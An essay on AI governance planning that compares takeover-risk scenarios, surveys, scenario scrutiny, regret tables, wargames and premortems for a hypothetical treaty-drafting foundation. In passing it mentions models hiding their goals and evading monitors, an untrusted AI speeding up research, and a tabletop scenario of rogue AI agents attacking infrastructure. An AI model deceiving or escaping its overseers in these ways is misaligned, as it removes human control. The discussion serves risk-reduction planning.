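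Dickens also credits the paper with some breadth. It proposes two lines of defence, one to keep a model from pursuing misaligned goals and another to limit the harm if it does anyway. If the first has a 70% chance of working and the second has an independent 60% chance, the chance that at least one works is 88%. The real figure may be lower, because a model that can hide its goals from its trainers may also be able to evade the people monitoring it.

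He thinks breadth matters most at the root of a plan, where a planner adds a whole new route instead of a backup for one step. This is right if she can add only one thing. An equally good backup for one of the eight conditions raises that condition's chance from 90% to 99%, but the whole route's chance only from 43% to 47%. A complete second route raises the total to 68%. However, a second route with eight steps takes far more work than one backup. If she used that work to give each of the eight conditions its own independent backup, the chance of success would rise to 0.99^8, or 92%. She can't back up the condition in the last row of the table, because it is a fact about the problem that nobody can change. If it is false, only a different route can succeed, such as an international halt.

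Dickens's favourite example of breadth is Barnett and Scher's comparison of four courses the world might take. He believes their preferred course, the off switch and halt, depends on the fewest conditions. But a course with few conditions can still be unlikely to work. If it depends on two independent conditions, each with a 40% chance of being met, the chance of meeting both is only 16%. Dickens accepts this in a footnote, saying that the joint probability of all the conditions is what really matters.

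### Why a long list can mislead

Multiplying eight probabilities assumes that the conditions are independent, and these aren't. For example, if progress is predictable, there is more likely to be time to develop protections. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI turns out to be manageable and all eight conditions hold, and a 20% chance that it doesn't and each condition independently has a 50% chance of holding. Each condition then has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all eight hold is about 80%, compared with 43% if they were independent. If nobody knows how the conditions are related, the chance that all eight hold could be anywhere between 20% and 90%.

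The same correlation makes backups less valuable. Three routes like the one in this example would together have about an 80% chance of success, hardly better than one alone, because they would nearly always fail in the same bad case. So if a critic is right that a plan's steps are correlated, that is a reason to be more hopeful about the plan but to expect less from its alternatives.

A list of the conditions one plan needs to succeed also leaves out the ways things could go well without that plan. *Success without dignity* argues that there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the communities and research fields working on the danger hardly grow. If that chance is 30% and a plan has an independent 43% chance of working, the total chance of avoiding a takeover is about 60%. That is higher than the plan's own 43%, but the plan adds only about 30 percentage points.

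Dickens's list is more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the chance of success. A funder reading it could see that no technical research will make Google use its computing power for alignment, and might decide to pay for work on a law that would.

### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) separates plans by how much political will they assume. Less political will means less time for safety work before AI becomes too powerful to control.

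| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | The company uses its lead for safety, then quickly hands the work to AI systems, perhaps in a "janky" way |
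| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | The team uses the limited computing power it has to get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a handover that might be safe |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | People try to create political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He still recommends putting most of the effort into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. In a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Nick Marsh labels the plans with nearly the same letters and judges Plans C and D the most likely and Plan A the least likely.

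One can see why Greenblatt favours the worse cases by working out what a project is worth:

Value = probability of the case × reduction in risk within it

Suppose the chance of Plan A is 5%, the chance of Plan C is 30%, and the risk of takeover under Plan C is 30%. (These figures are invented.) A project that removed the entire 7% risk under Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.35 percentage points. A project that only cut the risk under Plan C from 30% to 27% would lower it by 0.9 points. The risk is highest under Plan E, but hardly anyone in that case is willing to use what safety researchers produce.

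A project can also make a better case more likely. Its value is then the amount of probability it shifts from the worse case to the better one, multiplied by the difference in risk between them.

| Project | Effect | Value in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Better auditing once a treaty exists | Cuts the risk under Plan A from 7% to 4% | 5% × 3 = 0.15 |
| Ways for a company to get research from AI it doesn't trust | Cuts the risk under Plan C from 30% to 27% | 30% × 3 = 0.9 |
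| Safeguards that five people can run | Cuts the risk under Plan D from 50% to 48% | 35% × 2 = 0.7 |
| Equipment and diplomacy that make a treaty possible | Moves 2% of probability from Plan D to Plan A | 2% × 43 = 0.86 |
| Warnings that win over a few people inside companies | Moves 2% of probability from Plan E to Plan D | 2% × 25 = 0.5 |

On these figures, making a treaty possible is worth nearly as much as the best project for Plan C, even though a treaty remains unlikely. This is roughly why Marsh puts most weight on moving the world towards Plans A and B, although he agrees with Greenblatt about which cases are likely. The comparison depends heavily on whether a project can shift 2 percentage points of probability, which would be an extraordinary achievement for a small foundation but seems plausible for the whole effort to build verification equipment.

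Marsh does not count every move towards government control as progress. Under Plan B, the US government would commit significant national resources to a race with China. Marsh thinks this plan is safer than C or D, but he calls the race "pretty terrible" compared with a deal. The United States would have no obvious way to end it. It could try to impose its will on China, hand control to AI systems it might not be able to trust, or negotiate later, when there would be many more chips to count. China might also see what was coming and escalate. A planner who wants to make Plan B more likely and Plan D less likely should allow for the added risk of war, which estimates of AI takeover risk don't include.

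The risk under Plan C may also be much higher than 30%. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even in a version of Plan C where a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months and is willing to slow down for several of them. If the risk is 55%, moving 2 percentage points of probability from Plan C to Plan A would lower the overall risk by about 1 percentage point, twice as much as if it is 30%. So the worse someone thinks Plan C would go, the more reason they have to try to avoid it as well as prepare for it.

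### Asking the specialists

Few people can defend figures like these, so a planner may want to know what others think. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities ran its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* on behalf of Open Philanthropy. The survey went to 229 people the think tank believed knew the subject well, and 107 replied. They described their theory of victory, rated 53 sub-goals, suggested others, and estimated the risk from AI and when transformative AI would arrive.

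Michael Aird, who helped run the survey, explained the ratings in a 2023 episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. Respondents imagined Open Philanthropy spending $5 million a year on a sub-goal for at least five years, and rated how they would feel about it from −3 to 3. Many respondents trusted Open Philanthropy to spend the money carefully, so a high rating doesn't mean that a newcomer should try the same thing.

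Respondents were most enthusiastic about securing and monitoring the world's largest clusters of AI chips, convincing staff at leading companies in democracies that AGI poses massive threats, and having the US or UK government pay for security features in chips. They also liked better coordination among AI companies and a lower chance of war between great powers. They disliked more government spending on general AI research. Muehlhauser did not come to doubt such spending until the following year.

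The survey measured both how much respondents disagreed with each other and whether each thought more research or debate would be likely to change their rating. The standard deviation of a sub-goal's ratings was typically 1.3 points, and respondents were moderately open to changing their minds. When people disagree about a sub-goal, Aird suggests interviewing them or arranging a debate to find out why. If everyone is unsure, Aird suggests finding out what makes the question hard and then doing the research.

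At first, readers had to request access to the results. The forum post announcing the survey said they would also have to follow a policy on sharing its contents (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023). In July 2023 Aird, who posted as MichaelA, opened the summary to anyone with the link but kept the policy.

The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* is a poor guide to current priorities. It predates ChatGPT, and one of its authors warned in a comment on it that later readers might notice odd omissions. The designers also left out some broad aims, such as training more people to work on AI risk, because they considered them obviously important. They did not ask people to rate each sub-goal separately for each theory of victory, so two people who rated a sub-goal 2 might have had different theories in mind, such as a treaty or an American lead.

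In the discussion under johnswentworth (2023), *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance*, a critic made the more basic argument that a survey is the wrong way to find out which sub-goals are valuable. The critic thought researchers should instead reason backwards from the goal, attack each other's ideas and gather all the available options, mainly in the hope of finding sub-goals and obstacles that nobody had thought of. The critic agreed that a survey can help people learn what others believe.

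Nobody can rate an option that isn't on the survey's list, but the survey also asked people to suggest sub-goals of their own. One suggestion was to support independent organisations that audit AI companies and their models, which METR and others now do inside several companies. A planner who relies on reasoning alone can't easily see which of her assumptions other people would reject. She could work backwards from her goal and write down her own rating for each option before she looks at the survey. If she gives a 3 to something that most specialists gave a −1, she should find out why before she funds it.

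### Sub-goals that suit several visions

The foundation can't be sure which theory of victory is right, so it should prefer sub-goals that help under several. Aird recommends giving each theory a weight and then judging how much a sub-goal would help or harm it. The weight should reflect how much difference extra work would make, not just the theory's chance of success, because a theory may be likely to succeed without anyone's help.

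He gives two examples, which some invented scores can make more precise. Ways to monitor AI chips would help both an American-led effort to restrict dangerous AI and an international agreement to do so. Suppose they score 2 for each. American export controls on chips would help the first by concentrating advanced AI in the United States and its allies, but could harm the second by raising tension with China. Suppose they score 3 and −2. With equal weights, monitoring is worth 2 and export controls only 0.5. The controls come out ahead only if the foundation gives the American-led effort more than 80% of the weight. (Export controls might also help an agreement, as Aird notes, by giving the United States more leverage.)

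Extending the US lead over China raises the same difficulty, and not just in the balance-of-power visions that Delaney and colleagues describe. Marsh explains how it could help or hurt even a planner who wants a treaty. A country with a longer lead can spend more time on safety without falling behind. The prospect of losing badly may also persuade a reluctant China to negotiate, but if the United States is the reluctant one, a longer lead gives it even less reason to sign. The planner therefore needs to know which government is reluctant, and a single election could change that.

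Marsh suggests that policymakers could sometimes change the sub-goal so that it does less harm under other visions. Strict export controls encourage smuggling, which makes it harder to count the world's chips for a treaty, and they push China to build its own industry. He is more interested in allowing exports of chips that contain verification equipment. That would give American chipmakers a reason to develop the equipment and leave China with chips that inspectors could check.

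Better security at AI companies is the sub-goal that comes closest to being good under every vision. It would make models harder for rivals to steal, which matters to someone who wants a national lead, and would help prevent copies from spreading where inspectors can't reach them, which matters to someone who wants a halt. It would also help keep terrorists from getting a dangerous model.

Even so, Marsh worries about data centres secure enough to keep out foreign governments. Rivals would see less of what was happening inside, so a company could more easily let AI improve itself in secret. Companies might also rush more, since they have less reason to rush when they expect their models to be stolen soon after they build them. These concerns apply mainly to the strongest security, because a foreign intelligence service can still learn roughly how advanced a model is when it is protected only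 from criminals. A foundation that pays for the strongest security could require regular access for outside evaluators, so that somebody outside the company still knows what is going on.

Aird warns that almost any action in this field could plausibly do harm. Pursuing only sub-goals that nobody could object to would mean doing nothing. He advises choosing what looks best on balance, asking other people first, and taking the most care with actions that are hard to reverse. For instance, publishing a method for counting chips is harder to reverse than lending it to one government for a year.

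How long a sub-goal takes also affects when to start on it. Aird expected companies to change their practices faster than governments could negotiate a treaty. He therefore thought people should start working on treaties somewhat earlier than the chance of success alone would justify, and drop them if that chance later disappeared. A foundation might spend $300,000 a year for four years on a treaty between two governments, then find that neither will negotiate. It would have lost $1.2 million. But if it had waited, and the governments had unexpectedly asked for a text in the fourth year, it could not have made up for the three missed years of work by spending more.

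### Fit to the actor

The best sub-goal for the field may be a poor choice for a particular person or group. *Components of strategic clarity* lists things to map before choosing, including which institutions are active, where the talent and money are, which actors are worth influencing, and what tools each of them has. For example, an engineer who can build a network tap may have no idea how to get a bill passed, so a legislator is better placed to make companies report accidents.

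It helps to picture influence as a bullseye, with the decision-maker at the centre and the advisers who write her briefings in the next ring. Further out are the experts the advisers call, then journalists and campaigners, and finally the public. Suppose an idea has a one-in-three chance of getting from each ring to the next one in. An adviser's idea then has a 33% chance of reaching the decision-maker, an expert's 11%, and a journalist's about 4%. People in the outer rings can still matter, because one newspaper article may reach fifty advisers, but they should expect each idea they put forward to have less influence.

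Who is at the centre depends on the decision. For a treaty, it is the heads of two governments. For a rule that a new model must wait before it helps build the next one, it may be the head of research at an AI company. An engineer on that person's staff is in the second ring for the waiting rule but very far out for the treaty. The opposite may be true of a retired ambassador.

This can reverse the earlier ranking of projects. Getting useful research from AI that a company doesn't trust was worth 0.9 points if the company adopts the results. If the foundation has only a 10% chance of getting a company to adopt them, the project is worth 0.09 points to it. Making a treaty possible was worth 0.86 points. If the foundation could contribute a fifth of what that takes, its share would be about 0.17. Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on Plans C and D can therefore be wrong for a foundation whose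 contacts are diplomats, even if it is right for most people in AI companies.

The choice also depends on what others are already doing. Aird thinks reducing the chance of war between great powers is good under nearly any view, but that a newcomer would have little effect because so many people already work on it. Funders should also consider what others would do. If there is an 80% chance that a larger funder would have paid for the network tap anyway, the foundation's grant is responsible for only a fifth of the expected benefit. The foundation could do more by funding something the larger funder lacks the staff to look at.

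But a gap may exist because others considered the project and decided against it. Suppose ten groups consider the same harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If they decide independently and any one of them can go ahead alone, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will. The group that acts is likely to be the one that made the biggest mistake. Before funding a project that everyone else has passed over, the foundation should ask a few of the others whether they considered it and, if so, why they said no.

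Suppose the foundation has two former weapons inspectors on its board, good contacts in three foreign ministries and no engineers. It would do badly at designing a network tap. But the inspectors could ask those contacts which claims about a data centre governments most want verified. The engineers building such equipment still need to know this.

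## Testing a plan before acting on it

The foundation's board members have now asked their contacts which claims governments want verified, and have used the answers to form a plan. The foundation will pay lawyers to draft a treaty that lets inspectors stop any large training project within 24 hours, and will promote it in three foreign ministries. Nobody can run a trial of a treaty between rival powers, but the foundation can still look for faults on paper or in a meeting with keen critics.

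### Writing out what happens next

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, describes one way to test a plan. The planner writes a plausible, concrete story in which her proposal makes the world better. After each event, she asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that no actor could gain by acting differently, given what the others do. If one could, she has to change the story or explain why that actor doesn't do so.

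The foundation's story might begin with two governments signing the treaty in 2028 and registering every data centre above an agreed size. A company in one of the countries is three months from finishing a model that would put it ahead of its rivals. It could split the training among a dozen sites, each just too small to require registration. Its government would also benefit from the model, so it has little reason to object. From this story the foundation learns, before paying a lawyer, that the treaty has to count linked sites as one.

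The AI Futures Project describes six weaknesses that a story like this can expose. The simplest is that a proposal has no content beyond values nobody objects to. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI may find, when she tries to write the first scene, that she doesn't know what it would look like in practice. Another weakness is a bad analogy. For example, governments might plan to retrain workers displaced by AI because workers displaced by earlier machines moved into new kinds of jobs. In a story where AI can do all office work, AIs doing research may soon solve robotics, and then AI takes the jobs people retrained for.

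Some proposals leave out the difficult part. The writer Gwern asks what the United States would do after beating China to AGI. Suppose China responds with a crash programme that will succeed in a year. The United States could spend that year hacking Chinese projects, license its AI to China, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. People who want to win the race seldom say which option they would choose. Other proposals depend on somebody ignoring their own interests. For example, countries that were racing before they signed an agreement will probably look for ways out of it afterwards.

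The project found an inconsistency in its work while drafting the story that became *AI 2040: Plan A*. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman AI programmer. Then it noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. So it added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop this technology, and changed the policies it recommends for today.

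The last weakness is that a policy may miss the main problem. In the project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a fictional American company uses an AI called Agent-4 to make its research 50 times faster. The company isn't sure Agent-4 is aligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause would do little at this point, though it might have prevented some risky releases earlier. A supporter could answer that she is worried about criminals misusing AI, and that courts would still be able to enforce the law. The project accepts this answer. The two sides would at least have learned that they expect different futures.

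For a modest measure like this one, the project suggests finding a story in which it matters, then asking how much that story differs from what the author expects.

Passing the test doesn't show that a plan is good. The project compares it to requiring blueprints from builders who bid for a contract, which rules out unrealistic bids but doesn't show which bid is best. It also acknowledges four drawbacks. Readers get stuck on details, because a story doesn't show which parts the author is sure of or which ones matter. A story takes a busy official much longer to read than a list of principles. The author may become more confident while still confused about the parts she skipped over. She may also come to treat her story as what will happen, because people tend to think an event more likely once they can easily imagine it. The project describes this last drawback as possibly the biggest risk,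 and recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds.

A reader objected that leaders often don't follow their interests, citing Trump's tariffs and incoherent export controls, and thought a public insult from Xi could shift American policy a great deal. The AI Futures Project replied that it doesn't believe the world is in equilibrium and uses the question only as a sanity check. If a plan works only when a major actor behaves against its incentives, that counts against the plan, but its author can still argue that the actor probably will.

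This deals with plans that need a leader to be irrational in a helpful way, but not with plans, such as a treaty, that look fine until a leader is irrational in a harmful way. The foundation should therefore write a second version in which a president abandons the treaty in a fit of temper, and check how much of the plan still works. Another reader pointed out that stories often take for granted who has the authority to act. In this one, somebody has to order the power off at three in the morning, and the author should say whether the host government could overrule them.

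### Several options against several futures

Scenario scrutiny tests one plan, usually in one story. In scenario planning, people first describe several futures and then compare a range of options in each. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, sets out five futures built from six major uncertainties. The scenarios leave out new UK government policies so that officials can add one and consider what difference it makes.

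*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to set up a range of futures instead of planning around a single best guess. It also warns against planning for comfortable futures that merely seem probable. Tools designed for a difficult future often work in an easier one too.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has done one of the most thorough exercises of this kind for AI. Its team began with 25 uncertain features of the world and cut them to nine that were fairly independent, such as whether AI can automate AI research. The Centre says it treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2^9, or 512, combinations. It discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest, and consulted outside experts. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the five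 resulting scenarios.

The Centre for Future Generations then used the scenarios to choose policies for Europe in *AI Preparedness*, starting with more than forty options. Seven staff members independently scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how it would do in each scenario. They also said how confident they were in recommending it and voted for their ten favourites. The think tank kept twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. It flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three of the seven saw a serious downside in some scenario or thought its value depended heavily on which scenario occurred.

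The think tank rated six of the twenty very urgent: a single European capital market, government AI experts paid nearly as much as in industry, special zones for building data centres, AI-powered cyber defence, research on making models harder to misuse, and basic safety science. The others include equipment for verifying international agreements and a "CERN for AI". The table compares the think tank's judgments of two of the twenty.

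| Scenario | What happens | AI experts in government | Preparing for lost income tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows and AI spreads widely | Valuable, with lower stakes | Less urgent |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate | Important | Important |
| Arms Race | The US and China compete, at the expense of safety | Essential | Important |
| Diplomacy | An accident or evidence of danger leads to international rules | Vital | Useful |
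| Takeoff | AI automates its own development | Essential | Critical |

Hiring experts is a good choice in every row. The value of preparing for lost income tax depends much more on rapid automation, so "robust" covers very different options. The organisation that wrote the scenarios also assigned all the scores, which it acknowledges are subjective and only indicative.

A more serious problem is that the method scores each option separately and ignores how the options depend on one another. Yet the think tank tells governments not to pick and choose, because "partial implementation doesn't deliver partial results". If that is right, the whole package needs to be scored in each future, including futures in which governments adopt only six of the twenty options, and nobody did this.

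The method also tends to reject anything that is vital in one future and useless in the others, such as a fire extinguisher. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends keeping both measures that are valuable in many futures and measures that protect cheaply against the most severe ones. The foundation could apply the second test to a short emergency agreement that two governments might sign within days of a disaster. The agreement would probably never be used, but it would cost very little to write.

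The possibilities a set of scenarios omits matter as much as those it includes. The Centre for Future Generations discarded combinations in which the United States and China race without AI that can automate research, because it thought governments wouldn't escalate without the rapid gains such AI would bring. A planner who relies on its five scenarios will therefore not test her treaty against a race driven by fear alone. Scenarios also go out of date. In the Plateau scenario in the Centre's *The future of AI*, progress has levelled off by late 2026, which has not happened. Anyone using the set today should move the slowdown later or give that scenario less weight.

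### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

With a computer, a planner can test a plan in thousands of futures instead of five. Planners do this in robust decision making, a method developed at the American research organisation RAND. They aim for decisions that hold up when predictions are wrong, rather than for better predictions, as *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) explains. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) is a short introduction for policymakers.

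As a small example, take the foundation's treaty, which needs verification equipment. Suppose that dangerous AI could arrive in 1 to 10 years and the equipment could take 1 to 5 years to build. Counting in whole years, that makes 50 possible futures. The plan fails in the 10 where dangerous AI arrives before the equipment is ready. In all 10, the AI arrives within four years and the equipment takes at least two.

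The foundation might now revise the plan for that corner by posting inspectors inside the largest data centres with simple paper records until the equipment is ready. If this makes some inspection possible two years sooner, the plan fails in only 3 of the 50 futures. In all 3, the AI arrives within two years, so the foundation must find another idea for that case or accept the risk. A real analysis would include many more uncertainties and use software to search for the corners where the plan fails.

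The revised plan has a 6% chance of failing only if all 50 futures are equally likely, and nobody has said they are. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise a philosophical version of this worry about "robust satisficing", the rule of choosing an option that does well enough across many futures. The rule may seem sensible only because people implicitly assign probabilities to those futures, which the method was meant to avoid. They also ask why anyone should settle for "well enough" instead of looking for the most robust option.

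Nobody seems to have published a full application of robust decision making to AI governance. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* proposes one, and the article series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* teaches the techniques to AI governance researchers. Others want the same robustness without the computation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes.

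One likely reason for the gap is that the method needs a model of how actions lead to outcomes. Climate economists have such models, parts of which are based on decades of data. For AI, someone would have to write an equation for how the Chinese government would react to an American export ban, and running a bad equation ten thousand times doesn't make its results more reliable. The method could still help with narrower questions that people can model, such as how many inspectors a treaty would need if the number of data centres doubled.

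### A table of regrets

A planner can choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, a rule from this field that doesn't require a computer. An option's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best option would have done there. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a 2025 review of climate-economy models, describes the rule. Economists have used it on climate policy, for instance when they didn't know how strongly the climate responds to emissions.

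Suppose the foundation could fund preparations for a treaty, security at AI companies, or mathematical theory that might take decades to produce useful results. It scores each option in three futures. Higher scores are better, and the regrets are in brackets.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress, cooperation | Fast progress, rivalry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty preparation | 2 (6) | 9 (0) | 1 (5) | 6 |
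| Developer security | 4 (4) | 5 (4) | 6 (0) | 4 |
| Long-term theory | 8 (0) | 2 (7) | 1 (5) | 7 |

Security is the best option in only one future, but its largest regret is 4, the smallest of the three options. Now suppose the foundation thinks cooperation has a 60% chance and the other two futures 20% each. The expected value of treaty preparation is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 6. The expected value of security is 5 and that of theory is 3, so the foundation should prepare the treaty.

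The two rules disagree because only one of them uses the probabilities. Ignoring the foundation's 60% estimate would be odd if there were good reasons for it. But the foundation may have little idea how likely cooperation is, in which case it can work out how likely cooperation must be for the treaty to be the better choice. If the other two futures are equally likely, security is worth 5 whatever the chance of cooperation, and the treaty is better once that chance exceeds about 47%. The staff then only have to agree on whether cooperation is more or less likely than that.

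The regret rule also has an odd flaw in that adding an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose someone suggests a training programme for young researchers, which scores 12 if progress is slow and 0 otherwise. Its largest regret is 9, so the foundation would not pick it. But it raises the best score for slow progress from 8 to 12, which raises security's largest regret to 8. Long-term theory stays at 7 and becomes the recommended choice, although nothing about security or theory has changed.

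Another cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. This rule also favours security here, because security's lowest score is 4 and the other options' is 1. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes the rule as often too conservative, since a single terrible future can determine the choice, however unlikely it is.

The foundation could also divide its money. If a third of the money buys a third of the benefit, an equal split has a largest regret of about 3.7, lower than that of funding security alone. The split has an expected value of 4.7 on the 60% estimate, so the foundation would give up some expected value to reduce its largest regret. This calculation fails if projects need a minimum amount of funding, because a third of the money needed for a treaty may achieve nothing.

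How much caution makes sense depends on who is choosing. A government's plan is the only one its country has, so it should care a lot about that plan doing acceptably in every future. A small foundation is one of many, and if others are already paying for security, it can reasonably bet on the treaty. The field would then be more robust than if every funder had separately made the safe choice. The foundation should probably prepare the treaty if it thinks the chance of cooperation is well above 47%, or if other funders are already funding security, and otherwise choose security.

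### Playing the plan out

A planner who writes a story or a table decides what all the other actors do. In a tabletop exercise, other people play those actors and may do things the planner hasn't thought of. The AI Futures Project values its exercise partly because players who follow their roles' incentives produce scenarios that are roughly in equilibrium.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a format simple enough for others to copy. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They play senior members of the US government, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, they learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that nobody knows who is behind it, and they discuss what to advise the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI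 agents outside anyone's control launched the attack and are spreading around the world. They advise the president again and review their first decisions, while notetakers record what information and powers the players wished they had.

RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025. The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed, and the responses were incompatible. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilise against it, but if a rogue AI was, they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks. They therefore wanted the government to be able to trace an attack quickly. They also looked for actions that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Some suggested that shutdown switches would have to be physically built into machines, much as a data centre's power switch should work without its network.

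RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine such scenarios within a year. In a later report in the series, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) cover ten exercises about a virus designed with AI, with 119 participants. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

These exercises look for gaps in what a government could do in a crisis, but a group can also use one to test its own plan. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw to see whether their theories of change would survive rapid AI progress and international tension. The theories mostly did not survive. According to *AGI × Animals Wargame*, moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly overrode the campaigners' efforts, and campaigners struggled to make mass protest, one of their standard tactics, work against political crackdowns. The foundation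 could run a similar exercise in which people play two governments, an AI company and a chipmaker, while its director plays the foundation with its real budget.

The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game about a race between countries and companies to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Two of its findings should worry the foundation. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the option to delay. No team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, though many players knew about the risks. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly. In those games, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with a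 lot of research capacity cheated.

But these results don't show how often the same things would happen in the real world. They come from the reflections of the three lead facilitators, and the game's rules shape them. Teams compete, the facilitator invites them to cheat, and players who take risks with humanity's future face no real consequences. Players also may not act as the real decision-makers would. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, and that people playing governments often struggled to invent effective regulation. A policy may therefore fail in a game because the player representing the government has no experience writing policy.

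Repeated runs also add little evidence if the same kinds of people keep playing. In one of RAND's four runs, nine of the twelve participants were junior analysts. If the foundation can get only one person with government experience, that person should play the government most likely to refuse the treaty.

An exercise is therefore good evidence that a plan can fail in a certain way, but poor evidence of how likely that failure is. The foundation could change the treaty to make cheating easier to detect, then run the exercise again with different people and see whether anyone still cheats. *Rehearsing the Future* also says exercises train people to make decisions under time pressure, which would help the foundation's staff even if the exercise didn't change the plan.

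### Assuming the plan has failed

In some of RAND's runs, the players finish by asking what anyone could have done beforehand to prevent the disaster. A premortem also looks back from a disaster, but the participants invent it themselves. The person running it describes the plan, then tells everyone that it is now 2033 and the plan has failed completely. Everyone spends ten minutes silently writing down their own reasons why it failed. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until nobody has any left. The group picks the few reasons that are both serious and plausible, changes the plan to deal with them, and names someone responsible for each change.

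One of the former weapons inspectors at the foundation might write that the inspectors were stuck at an airport for two days because the treaty didn't cover visas. The treasurer might write that the foundation's main donor held shares in AI companies and lost most of his fortune in 2029. A junior researcher might write that everyone liked the diplomats too much to notice that they had no influence. She has thought so for months, but saying so is much easier once the director has told her the plan failed and asked her to explain why.

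Worries like the treasurer's and the researcher's are the main thing a premortem can catch that the other methods often miss. The treasurer's worry would not appear in a story about governments, and the researcher would probably not have raised hers in a game with the diplomats present. Having people write alone first also keeps the most senior person from setting the direction.

A premortem cannot reveal what nobody in the room knows. If no one there understands how companies train models, no one will write that a company split its training among small sites. A premortem also produces reasons for failure without showing which are likely, and people can always explain a failure they have been told to assume. A group that tries to guard against all of them will end up with a plan too complicated to carry out. The procedure also doesn't test whether changes to the plan work, because the other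 side never responds to them.

The foundation could begin with a premortem, since it takes about an hour, and invite an engineer and a sceptical official as well as its own staff. It could then write a one-page story of the revised plan, which might take a day, and base a tabletop exercise on it. If the premortem shows that the three foreign ministries have no say over AI, the foundation should choose different ministries before it organises the exercise.

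## Tracking the facts on which the plan depends

Suppose the foundation has moved its treaty work to ministries that do have a say over AI, and has fixed the worst gaps it found through its story and exercise. The plan can still go out of date once work begins. Dangerous AI may come sooner than the staff assumed, or an election may bring in ministers who don't care about inspectors. The director can't follow everything in AI, so she has to decide which facts to watch and what she will do if they change.

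### What is worth watching

A fact is worth tracking if a plausible change in it would change the action. If the foundation would draft the same treaty whether one billion or three billion people used chatbots, it doesn't need to track the number.

How soon AI will overtake human experts is a different matter. Suppose the foundation can afford either its school for inspectors or the short emergency agreement that governments could sign after a disaster. The school is a long project, worth 10 if AI has not overtaken top experts before 2028 and 1 if it has. The emergency agreement is worth 4 either way. If p is the chance that AI has not overtaken the experts by then, the school is worth:

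10p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 9p

This is more than 4 only if p is above one third.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so p, the chance that it won't, is also 35–65%. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown; a slowdown would raise p. The school is the better choice across this range, but when p is 35% it scores only 4.15, against 4 for the emergency agreement. If the school were worth 9 instead of 10, the break-even point would rise to 37.5%, and the emergency agreement would be better at the lowest estimate of p.

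If the foundation could find out for certain when this AI will arrive, it would pick the better project each time. Using the same figures, at p = 35% it would then average 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 4 = 6.1, which is 1.95 more than it can expect from its best choice now. At p = 95%, the same knowledge would add only 0.15, because the school would nearly always be the right choice anyway. A planner should therefore work out her break-even point before paying for forecasts, since they are worth most when her current estimate is close to it.

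### Six strategic parameters

Convergence Analysis quotes the researcher Matthijs Maas, who uses "strategic parameters" to mean features of the world that determine which actions are necessary, viable or beneficial. Which features count depends on who is planning. A foreign minister can negotiate a treaty with China, but most charities can only plan around their country's relations with China. Lists of parameters can also become unmanageable. Convergence Analysis cites a paper by Kilian and colleagues with 14 parameters, whose possible values combine into more than 15 million scenarios. The break-even test helps to shorten such a list.

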